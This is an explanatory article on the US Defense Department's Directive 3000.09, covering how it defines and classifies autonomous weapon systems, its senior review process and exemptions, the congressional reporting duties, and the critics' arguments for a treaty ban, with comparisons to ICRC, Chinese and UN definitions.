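# DoD Directive 3000.09 and Its Definition of Autonomous Weapon Systems

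## What the directive says and how it sorts weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US military's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. The department issued it on 21 November 2012 and revised it on 25 January 2023. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that wrote the revision, calls the 2012 version the world's first policy on such weapons. People far outside the Pentagon now use the directive's terms in their arguments. Its definitions came up in February 2026 in the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over using Anthropic's model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

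### Who wrote it, and whom it binds

A directive is internal policy. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) sets the rules for such documents. (The Department of Defense has used Department of War as a second name since September 2025.) Under these rules, a directive sets policy, assigns responsibilities and delegates authority to the department's own parts, such as the armed services, the combatant commands and the defense agencies. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can approve one like 3000.09. The services and commands have to follow it, but it is not a statute passed by Congress, and the department's leaders can rewrite or cancel it themselves. It does not apply to the public or other government agencies, because the department has to put rules for them into the Code of Federal Regulations.

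The office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy produced both versions. Paul Scharre, now at the think tank Center for a New American Security, led the working group that drafted the first, and Ashton Carter signed it as Deputy Secretary. Kathleen Hicks approved the second a decade later, when she held the same post. A few months before the first version appeared, the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, had urged the Pentagon to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", according to the Federation of American Scientists.

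The reissue was partly routine. Under the 2012 text, the directive would expire on 21 November 2022 unless the Department of Defense reissued, cancelled or recertified it within five years. The campaign group Human Rights Watch interpreted the original as a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, responds that every department directive has a limited life and that this one restricted neither development nor use. The department removed the expiry clause in May 2017, in an amendment that otherwise updated titles and references, leaving a general rule that directives come up for review every ten years.

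Horowitz also gives substantive reasons for the 2023 revision. Outsiders thought the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many insiders thought the directive banned them. The war in Ukraine had shown how jamming cuts pilots off from their drones. Since 2012, the department had also adopted principles for AI and set up an office to speed its use. The 2023 text is still the latest published version, although a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, as DefenseScoop reported in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

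### The definition, phrase by phrase

The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...".

The phrase *once activated* limits the definition to what happens after someone launches the weapon or switches it on. A commander has normally approved the mission and set its limits before then, but neither those decisions nor the activation itself keeps a weapon out of the category. Horowitz imagines a future air-to-air missile. A commander authorizes the use of force and an operator launches the missile, both before it has a target. Its seeker (the sensor that finds the target) then starts searching with a computer-vision algorithm, and nobody can overrule the missile after launch.

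To meet the definition, a weapon must be able to both select and engage targets. The glossary doesn't define "engage", which roughly means to attack, but the directive covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force, including some forms of electronic attack. The glossary defines target selection as "the identification of" a target, or of a specific group of targets, "for engagement". A missile that steers itself into an aircraft the pilot has picked out engages the target without selecting it.

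*Without further intervention by an operator* means that the weapon does not need further action from an operator, whom the directive defines as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". A weapon that would fire if its operator did nothing is autonomous, even if the operator is watching it and ready to switch it off.

The directive defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system as one designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions. The directive still counts these weapons as autonomous weapon systems, though supervision can affect how much review they need.

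A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition to the target, provided that the operator keeps the decision about what to attack. The class also includes "fire and forget" munitions that lock on after launch, for which the crew uses tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that only the selected targets are within the seeker's field of search when it switches on.

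The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that *can* select targets and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that *is intended* to attack only targets an operator has selected, so some weapons fit both definitions. Just Security's example is the Altius, an Anduril drone that can reportedly run a whole mission by itself, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each engagement. The 2023 text addresses part of this overlap. If a weapon has any mode in which it is meant to work autonomously, it cannot count as purely semi-autonomous when officials decide whether it needs senior review, an extra approval by top defense officials. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, cites the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air defenses as weapons with several such modes.

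### A test of who chooses the target

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) observes that these definitions rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and much less on the weapon's sophistication. It matches full autonomy with the popular label human "out of the loop," supervised weapons with "on the loop," and semi-autonomous ones with "in the loop." The directive does not require a human in the loop, and Horowitz says its drafters left the phrase out on purpose.

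The classification therefore does not depend on several things that people associate with autonomous weapons, including artificial intelligence. A weapon can select targets by a simple fixed rule, and one that relies heavily on AI may still wait for an operator to choose. Horowitz told reporters at the release that autonomous weapon systems "are certainly not synonymous with artificial intelligence", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023). Kahn considers the clear separation of the two one of the improvements made in 2023.

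The directive covers both crewed and remotely operated armed platforms. A weapon's force need not be lethal for the directive's definition to apply. United Nations talks use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems" but have no agreed definition of it. The Congressional Research Service presents the directive's definition as a definition of that term, although the directive's definition does not contain the word "lethal".

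### Why "that formation" differs from "any tank of this model"

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on how narrowly an operator must select its targets. If an operator could "select" all enemy armor with one order, nearly every weapon would qualify. The 2012 directive used the phrase "specific target group" without defining it. The 2023 version defines it as a discrete set of potential targets, such as a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class of targets does not qualify, nor does a type, such as one model of tank. Scharre says the phrase had caused considerable confusion and considers the definition the most significant clarification in the new version.

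The directive gives no reason for the line, but one is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a commander has video of nine tanks at the edge of a wood and orders a strike on them. The commander knows where the tanks are and can see what is next to them. Whichever of the nine the missile hits, a person had already decided to attack it.

Now suppose the order is to destroy any tank of that model within 20 kilometers. The commander has approved a description before anyone knows which objects will fit it. One tank may be parked beside a school, and friendly forces may have captured another. The weapon hits whichever tank its sensor matches to the description. In the directive's terms, that match is target selection, and no operator made it. It is harder to decide how far a formation can scatter before it stops being "that formation," and the directive does not define a limit.

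### Four weapons classified

A homing missile fired at one tank formation is semi-autonomous because the crew has selected a specific target group and the missile only homes in on a vehicle within it. This classification depends on how the crew uses the missile. If they fire it into a valley where several columns may be moving, the seeker could lock onto tanks that nobody selected, and the missile would no longer be working as described in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.

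A loitering munition is a flying weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. Suppose its crew chooses an area and sends one to find any radar of a given type. A type is not a specific target group, and no operator has identified a particular radar at launch. The munition does that itself and then attacks, so it is autonomous. It is operator-supervised only if someone can call off the attack in time. The usual real example is Israel's Harpy, which sought out radar emitters from the early 1990s. Just Security describes it as "arguably" autonomous under the definition. That qualification seems reasonable, because a crew that had already located one radar and sent the munition against only that radar would have selected the target themselves.

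The Phalanx is a large Gatling gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft. Horowitz explains that a person normally controls it directly. When more threats come in than a person can track, the operator switches the gun to an automatic mode, which engages them faster than a human could. The operator activates the system by switching modes, but the gun picks out each missile on its own, so in this mode the Phalanx is an autonomous weapon system. When a sailor is watching and can stop it, it is an operator-supervised one. It needs no senior review because its job is purely defensive.

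The last weapon is a drone whose pilot, at a ground station, picks each target from the video feed. Software may keep the aircraft level, follow a moving truck and guide the missile after release. The system is still semi-autonomous because the pilot selects every target, even though nobody is on board and however much computing it contains. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025 shows how much automation this class can include. According to Just Security, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but the quadcopters could correct their course after losing the signal, identify and rank targets with onboard computer vision, and detonate automatically on impact.

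### What the directive leaves out

Some weapons and systems fall outside the directive whatever their degree of autonomy:

- cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone without weapons
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually, for instance by laser or wire
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

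The final item is new in the 2023 text. Mines are excluded only because the list names them. Once armed, a mine goes off against whatever triggers it with no operator involved, which sounds much like the definition of an autonomous weapon system. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes Horowitz as telling reporters on a call that other policies already govern systems in cyberspace and that the department saw no need to add them.

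### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Set beside the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the current wording differs as follows.

| Item | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon system | "without further intervention by a human operator" | "without further intervention by an operator" |
| Supervised class | "human-supervised" | "operator-supervised" |
| Operator | "a person who operates a weapon system" | "a person who operates a platform or weapon system" |
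| Target selection | "the determination that" a target or group "is to be engaged" | "the identification of" a target or group "for engagement" |
| Specific target group | no definition | a discrete group; a class or type does not qualify |
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that loses communications | must not select and engage targets that no authorized operator had selected | no such rule |

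The 2023 directive shortened "human operator" to "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon system. The operator is still a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledges in its review of the new text. Scharre writes that there is "no need to worry about bots controlling bots" and judges the core of the definition unchanged. The Congressional Research Service's primer still quoted the old wording, "human operator", in March 2026.

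Officials described the whole revision in similar terms. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change" and spoke of "clarifications and refinements", and an unnamed official in a Department of Defense news story called it "a clarification, not a major change". Scharre and Horowitz each worked on one of the versions, so they are not neutral, but a comparison of the two texts supports their account of the definition of an autonomous weapon system.

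The new definition of target selection, which replaces "determination" with "identification", is harder to accept as a mere clarification. Determining that something is to be attacked is a decision. Identification is closer to recognition, and the directive lets software in a semi-autonomous weapon perform "identifying potential targets". A machine may therefore identify potential targets, but identifying a target for engagement now counts as selection. The practical effect is probably small, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still reserves "the decision to select" for the operator, but the old wording was clearer. Scharre, who annotates only the changes he considers most significant, does not mention this edit.

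He also does not mention that the 2023 text has no equivalent of the 2012 rule on lost communications. That rule required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that the weapon would not start choosing its own targets if the link failed or degraded. The 2023 directive still covers such drones. A drone designed to pick its own targets once jamming cuts the link has an autonomous mode, so it counts as an autonomous weapon system and, with a few exemptions, needs senior review. A drone that would do so only through a fault comes under general provisions. The directive lists degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must guard against, and a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its commander and operator intended must break it off or get further input from the operator.

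## The case for human judgment and internal review instead of a ban

The directive does not prohibit any of the weapons it defines. The armed services may build one that picks its own targets if it passes realistic tests and a legal review, trained people are accountable for its use and, for many designs, senior officials approve it twice. The policy's best-known defenders are Scharre, Horowitz and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Horowitz argues that an autonomous weapon should meet the same standard as every other weapon, which is to work as intended and be usable within the law. On this view, the standard already rules out weapons that fail it, so a ban would only add a prohibition on some that meet it.

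### The missing "human in the loop" rule

Many officers have believed that the policy is stricter than this. Allen's 2022 paper for CSIS, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, gives two examples. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on the military's defenses against drones, said in 2021 that existing policy required a person to authorize each engagement at some point. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, described a similar limit on lethal force against people, and a news outlet reported it as official policy. Allen wrote that no such rule exists in the directive or in any other department policy. He found Pelini's mistake especially odd because some of the counter-drone systems that Pelini thought were forbidden don't even need a senior review under the directive.

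Horowitz thinks the misreading does harm because developers hold back for fear of rules that don't exist. He traces it to two meanings of "loop". One is the decision to authorize the mission and send the force out, which a person always makes. The other is supervision of a weapon after launch, which "human in the loop" implies but an ordinary guided missile may not have. He would drop the phrase for everything except nuclear weapons, where the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a separate policy document, promises a human in the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use.

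### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It does not require a human in the loop. The glossary does not define the quoted phrase. The fullest official explanation is in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a United States working paper for the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons.

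US officials kept "appropriate" flexible because they think the right amount of human involvement differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon. Less involvement is sometimes better. For example, Phalanx can hit an incoming missile faster and more accurately than a gunner aiming by hand, so requiring manual aiming would make the ship's crew less safe. The officials also expected technology to overtake any fixed standard soon after states agreed on it. A weapon that would be dangerously indiscriminate if built today might, with later technology, spare more civilians than the alternatives. The main US argument for review over prohibition is that reviewers can judge a specific weapon instead of guessing about future ones, as a ban would require.

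The paper distinguishes judgment over the use of force from control of the weapon. In its example, an operator controls every aspect of a weapon but presses the approval button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike, and so exercises little judgment, if any. Automation can also serve a person's intentions while taking control away. An Air Force system, for example, takes the controls for a few seconds when a plane is about to fly into the ground, then returns them to the pilot once the danger is over.

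The 2018 paper gives two ways for a commander to judge an attack beforehand when the weapon will choose the target. The commander can confine the weapon to an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, much as artillery crews fire at an area of land. Or the commander can use a weapon that responds only to a signature that civilian objects do not normally have, such as the emissions of an enemy radar. The *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) listed what a commander should weigh when the targets are unknown at activation, including the civilians likely to be in the area while the weapon is operating, how reliably it selects military objectives, and how many such objectives it is likely to meet.

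Under the order to destroy any tank of one model within 20 kilometers, the commander judges an area, a period of time and an error rate rather than each tank, and US officials regard that as human judgment over the use of force. Whether it is enough depends heavily on the setting. Horowitz finds it easier to imagine a reliable algorithm for identifying enemy ships or planes than one for deciding whether a person is a combatant. He can picture uncrewed jets attacking enemy bombers and launching missiles on their own after a commander has approved the mission. He finds an autonomous tank harder to imagine because it could meet so many different targets and circumstances, and he expects that it would need close oversight and a narrow mission.

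This flexibility makes the standard difficult to fail, because the directive sets no minimum level of human judgment. The 2018 paper's clearest example of too little judgment is an operator who merely presses a button to approve each strike. Since a person approves every strike, that weapon would normally count as semi-autonomous. It would have to meet the design standard but would not need the senior review.

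US officials are firmer on accountability. They wrote in 2018 that machines are not "intervening moral agents", so a commander who uses an autonomous weapon must still make the legal judgments and remains accountable for them. The 2020 paper extends responsibility to designers, developers and the officials who authorize a purchase, each for their own decisions under the law of war. But legal responsibility depends on the information people had at the time, and accidental harm to civilians from a malfunction is not in itself a violation. If a well-tested weapon, properly used, accidentally hits a bus, there may be accountable people at every stage even though no one broke the law. This makes the work done before anyone uses the weapon especially important, and the United States (2019) accordingly called internal testing and review essential to carrying out the law of war.

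### The senior review

The Department of Defense requires all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to undergo a legal review and testing under realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. Autonomous weapon systems that aren't exempt also need a senior review, which requires approval from three officials before formal development and another approval from three officials before fielding.

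| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations show that the controls, doctrine and training allow it, and that crews can use the weapon lawfully |
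| Time and area | The weapon will finish engagements within the limits its commander and operator intend, or else stop or ask for input | No separate check |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate check |
| Failures | The design minimizes their likelihood and consequences | Safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity features are in place, with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
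| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed the weapon under those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Operators | No separate check | Training is adequate and the controls are easy to understand |
| AI, if any | Plans exist to follow the department's AI principles | Use of the AI will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

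Time limits matter because circumstances change. The 2018 US paper gives an example in which negotiators reach a cease-fire after a commander has authorized an attack. Hitting the target would then be an "unintended engagement", even though the commander had approved it. The checks on time and area and on non-targets come only at the first stage, when the weapon is still largely a design. The general testing rules cover time and area again later, but they have no equivalent line on non-targets.

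The directive's glossary explains minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, not as eliminating them entirely. It also rules out minimizing failures by never firing the weapon.

Horowitz stresses that research, prototyping and early experiments need no senior review because they come before formal development. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, whatever purchasing process it came through. A military service that sends a prototype to war therefore cannot avoid the second review, required before fielding, by calling the deployment an experiment.

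The defenders disagree about how demanding the review is. Allen called it "incredibly rigorous" and counted 11 requirements in the 2012 version, each needing considerable evidence. Horowitz calls it a simple checklist built from rules that already apply to weapons. The table fits Horowitz's description better, since most of its entries restate duties found elsewhere in the directive. The review adds a requirement that three very senior officials sign off on the answers.

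### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review, though they still go through the ordinary approval process:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people in them, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, by engaging materiel targets (equipment, as opposed to people) in order to intercept sudden or massed attacks
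- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that engage materiel targets to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic jamming, against materiel targets

A gun turret at an occupied base could detect incoming missiles and fire at them by itself, while a soldier watches and can stop it. The turret would be an autonomous weapon system, but it would meet every condition of the second exemption because someone supervises it, it fires only at materiel, and it intercepts attacks that leave no time for a person to aim.

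If the software were changed so that the same turret, at the same base and with the same soldier watching, also fired at people who approached the fence, it would need the senior review before formal development and again before fielding. Neither defensive exemption would apply, because people are not materiel. The turret fires bullets, so it would not qualify for the exemption for non-lethal force, and it picks its own targets, so it would not be semi-autonomous. The base commander could not turn the setting on alone, because the directive requires specific approval before a combatant command uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. If the soldier had to select each person before the turret fired, the turret would be semi-autonomous and therefore exempt.

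The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need" if any one of the four officials who take part in its two stages requests it. The directive does not define urgent need. The waiver covers the senior approvals and the checks that go with them. The provision does not mention the testing rules or the services' separate duty to conduct legal reviews, so the weapon should still have been tested and legally reviewed, but the senior officials would no longer have to confirm this.

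### What the 2023 revision changed in the process

Allen had asked the Pentagon to publish a diagram showing which weapons need review. The 2023 directive includes a flow chart that program managers can use to check each exemption. A new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group supports the officials who make the review decisions. Its members come from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and the Joint Staff. The group also advises the services, when they ask, on whether a weapon needs review.

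Allen had also worried that, because engineers retrain machine-learning software often, the review process could become impossible to complete if each update required new signatures. Under the 2023 text, a previously approved weapon needs a new review only if changes to its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures are substantial enough to take it outside the original approval. Smaller updates still need testing. The directive does not specify how large a change has to be, which leaves the department considerable discretion over software whose behavior can change with new data.

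The revision added the department's 2020 AI ethical principles, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governability is the most concrete of these for weapons, because it calls for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It is not obvious how a reviewer would apply this principle to a missile that nobody can recall after launch.

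The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is also new. A supervised gun that protects a robotic patrol boat by shooting down attacking drones no longer needs senior review. Unlike the exemption for crewed ships, this one does not require the attack to be sudden or massed.

### The public record of reviews

In March 2019, more than six years after the policy began, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Allen wrote in 2022 that no organization in the department had even tried to put a weapon through it, and he suggested that this was the strongest proof of the review's rigor. That inference is weak, because the services may have had no such weapon ready or may have kept their designs inside the exempt classes. Allen's own examples also include officers who thought the policy forbade weapons it allows.

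Officials became less forthcoming after the revision. In October 2023, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* described months of unanswered questions. A spokesperson would not discuss the review of "any particular weapon system" and gave no explicit reason. That August, a senior defense expert had said that the new process had started but that the details were classified. This remark is the closest thing to public confirmation that the department has begun a review, and the expert did not say whether any weapon had passed.

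Officials were still silent about particular weapons in December 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024). In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them. In July 2026, Just Security found no reports of the US military deploying offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but also no direct official denial. It considers the directive most naturally read to mean that the military does not currently authorize their deployment. However, the directive permits such weapons once the right officials have approved them, and the Pentagon will not discuss those approvals, so the text alone cannot settle whether deployment is authorized.

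The defenders' case depends on the department following rules that it wrote for itself. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In that report, defense officials acknowledged that weapons and other projects with AI do not always closely adhere to the department's AI guidelines. This is not a finding about the senior review, but that review is supposed to verify consistency with the AI principles, among other things.

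### Can anyone outside check?

Critics can fairly object that outsiders cannot verify such a review. The same department builds the weapon, decides whether it is exempt and conducts the review. It can also waive the review in an emergency, when the pressure to overlook a flaw is likely to be greatest. If a program office wrongly classifies a weapon as exempt, the three officials may never see it, because the directive requires only internal documentation of that decision and the working group advises only on request.

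The Pentagon has replied in general terms that the policy ensures it can field such weapons safely, responsibly and lawfully. Officials have not spelled out the obvious reason for secrecy, which is that an enemy could use a review file to learn a weapon's targets, its weaknesses and the countermeasures its designers expect. In its 2020 paper, the United States told other governments that states should share weapons reviews "where appropriate", subject to national security and commercial secrets. Horowitz sees the benefits of review as mainly internal to the military. The review prompts leaders to take a second look at a weapon that might raise concerns, and it gives the troops who will use the weapon more reason to trust it. Those benefits are real and don't depend on publicity, but they don't help a citizen or a foreign government find out whether the review ever stops a weapon.

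Congress requires the Defense Department to disclose some of its decisions under the directive. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to report and explain any change to the directive to the defense committees within 30 days. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* adds an annual report, with the first due by 31 December 2025 and the requirement ending on 31 December 2029. Each report must list the lethal autonomous weapon systems that senior officials have approved under the directive and those that received a waiver, with dates for both, as well as those under review and those that did not pass.

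U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* gives the Secretary 30 days to notify the committees of any waiver. The notice must include the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The section also adds legal reviews to the annual report, so the Secretary must now disclose any weapon whose legal review was waived. Both duties carry over to any directive that replaces 3000.09.

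These laws address the objection about waivers better than the one about secrecy. A Deputy Secretary can no longer lawfully waive the review without telling Congress. But the reports go to the committees, and neither provision requires their publication. The main text must be unclassified, though the Secretary may add a classified annex. Section 1066 does not define "lethal autonomous weapon systems", which leaves the department some room to decide what belongs on the lists. Some senators want to legislate on the weapons themselves, as in the U.S. Senate's *S. 4697* (2026), a bill on design and safety requirements. Under the enacted rules, the turret that fires only at missiles would appear on none of the four lists, because it is exempt from senior review and needs neither approval nor a waiver.

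## The case for prohibitions and a treaty

The directive's main critics think some autonomous weapons should be illegal however carefully officials review them, so better reporting to Congress would not satisfy these critics. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic made this case together in 2023, soon after the reissue. Human Rights Watch had co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of campaign groups, in 2012. These groups want a treaty that bans both weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control and autonomous weapons that target people. All other autonomous weapons would stay legal under rules that keep a person in meaningful control. By 2023, Human Rights Watch counted more than 70 states that wanted a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions. The International Committee of the Red Cross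 (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, also wanted one.

The directive falls short of this standard because it bans nothing. It does not treat never firing a weapon as an acceptable way to minimize failures, but Human Rights Watch thinks this may be the right rule for some weapons.

### Four objections and the official replies

A defense official briefed campaigners five days after the directive's 2023 release. In Human Rights Watch's published account, the official explains several wording changes and declines to discuss individual weapons, but does not address the four objections below. US papers at the United Nations and the Pentagon's own rules come closest to an official reply.

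The directive is a policy that the Pentagon can withdraw. Such rules can change quickly. President Obama restricted anti-personnel mines in 2014, President Trump lifted the restrictions in 2020 and President Biden restored them in 2022. Human Rights Watch also thinks the directive's 2023 wording is softer. The 2012 text called for procedures to "ensure" that weapons were robust, while the 2023 text calls for "sufficient confidence", a phrase that appears six times in 2023 and never in 2012. The US position is that the law of war binds American forces whatever the directive says, and that fixed rules would become outdated as technology improves. The law of war would still apply without the directive, but it does not contain the senior review, which would end if the directive were withdrawn. A treaty is harder to undo, but states can still leave one. In 2025, five European states that border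 Russia announced that they were leaving the treaty against anti-personnel mines.

The directive also binds only the Defense Department. It does not apply to police and border agencies, or to the CIA, which has played an active part in US drone strikes. If the CIA bought the same loitering munition as the Army, the directive would not require it to test the weapon or seek the approval of senior officials. Under the Pentagon's rules, the department cannot use a directive to govern another agency. Only the president or Congress could close this gap, so Human Rights Watch asks for a national law or policy that covers the whole government.

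The most serious moral objection to the directive is that it permits weapons that target people. A tank remains a military object whatever its crew intends, but attacking a soldier becomes illegal once the soldier surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. A sensor would have to recognize that change. Many critics also think it is wrong for a machine to choose a person to kill, even if it never makes a mistake. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called such weapons "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable". On 3 December 2026, the ICRC published a new call for a specific ban in *Machines should not make life and death decisions*.

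US officials reply that the law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, that enemy fighters are lawful targets, and that better machines might spare more bystanders. The directive treats people and equipment differently, but Human Rights Watch complains that it does so mainly by loosening the rules for weapons that attack equipment. Horowitz doubts whether an algorithm could reliably identify a combatant, which supports the critics. But those doubts could fade as the technology improves, and then only the moral argument would support a permanent ban. People who reject that argument have good reason to prefer case-by-case review.

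Finally, critics suspect that the directive makes these weapons easier to develop. The International Human Rights Clinic warned that it "could facilitate" development instead of controlling it, because detailed procedures give program managers a path to approval. The directive also allows foreign sales that go through the existing security and disclosure checks, and the United States loses exclusive control of a weapon once it is sold abroad. Defenders of the policy would accept part of this criticism, since making development easier is partly the policy's purpose. Horowitz, for example, wants developers to stop holding back over rules that don't exist. Neither side has shown that the directive sped up the development of any particular weapon, which is hard to check because the reviews are secret.

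The 2023 directive redefined "unintended engagement", and the dispute over the new wording matters for civilians. In 2012, the term meant a use of force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend to target. In 2023, it became force "against" such people or objects. If a missile hits the right tank and also wrecks the water main beside it, the old definition arguably covers the damage to the water main, and the new one apparently does not. The official told campaigners that the change was meant to broaden the term. In one respect it does, because a shot at the wrong target now counts even if it misses. But Human Rights Watch is right that the new wording no longer clearly covers incidental harm, and the directive uses this term for the failures that designers must minimize.

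### How the 2012 definition reached the United Nations

The directive was issued a year before diplomats took up the subject, so they could draw on its definition. In April 2013, Christof Heyns, the UN expert on extrajudicial executions, reported to the Human Rights Council on "lethal autonomous robotics", which he defined in nearly the Pentagon's words. That November, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects, agreed to hold informal expert meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts replaced these meetings in 2017, and the United States presented the directive's definitions to it.

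The Pentagon's verbs, "select" and "engage", are still in the group's texts. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, described a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. It added that having a person set the target's parameters does not by itself take a weapon out of the category.

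In September 2026 the group adopted a revised version by consensus. It covers any set of weapons and technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with fatal results, without its operator intervening. Unlike the directive's definition, it mentions loss of life. It is a working description for the talks and is not part of any treaty.

The new wording also makes it less clear which components count as part of the weapon system. Earlier drafts required them to be "functionally integrated". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, which the old wording excluded because the battery can fire without the station. The group's chair considers the new phrase, "operating together", equivalent, but the article argues that it could cover sensors and analysis software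 that might contribute to an attack. States might then have to review the legality of equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon.

### One weapon under four definitions

The ICRC's 2021 position defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". It explains that the weapon's sensors trigger the strike when something matches a general target profile, so the user does not choose the specific target and may not know what it will be. This definition covers some mines, which the directive explicitly excludes.

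China proposed a much narrower definition in 2018. Its position paper listed five basic features of lethal autonomous weapons: they are lethal, they act without human control throughout their task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill regardless of conditions and targets, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 China used much the same features to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons.

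A loitering munition that recognizes one model of tank could be built in two versions. Neither learns in flight, and the crew can call off either one. In the first version, the crew sends the munition over an area to attack any tank of that model. In the second, the software limits it to a formation the crew has marked, and the munition picks a tank within that formation.

| Definition | Any tank of the model in an area | One marked formation |
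|---|---|---|
| The directive | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| ICRC, 2021 | Autonomous | Arguably autonomous, since nobody chose the particular tank |
| UN expert group, 2026 | Autonomous, since the tank's crew could die | Open to dispute |
| China, 2018 | Not covered | Not covered |

China's definition leaves out both versions of the munition because the crew can stop it, and it neither attacks regardless of target nor learns. A complete ban on weapons that meet China's definition would therefore leave the munition legal. Such a ban might prohibit very little that any army wants, since a weapon that kills indiscriminately and cannot be stopped is already illegal and dangerous to its owner.

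A ban on everything that meets the directive's definition would have the opposite problem, because it would outlaw the first version of the munition and the Phalanx gun in its automatic mode, even when the gun is shooting down missiles aimed at a ship. Human Rights Watch accepts that an exception for local defense against equipment may be legitimate. Most supporters of a treaty therefore combine a broad definition with narrower bans. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and it would regulate the others. Under its proposal, an army could keep the tank-hunting munition, subject to strict conditions.

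### What meaningful human control would require

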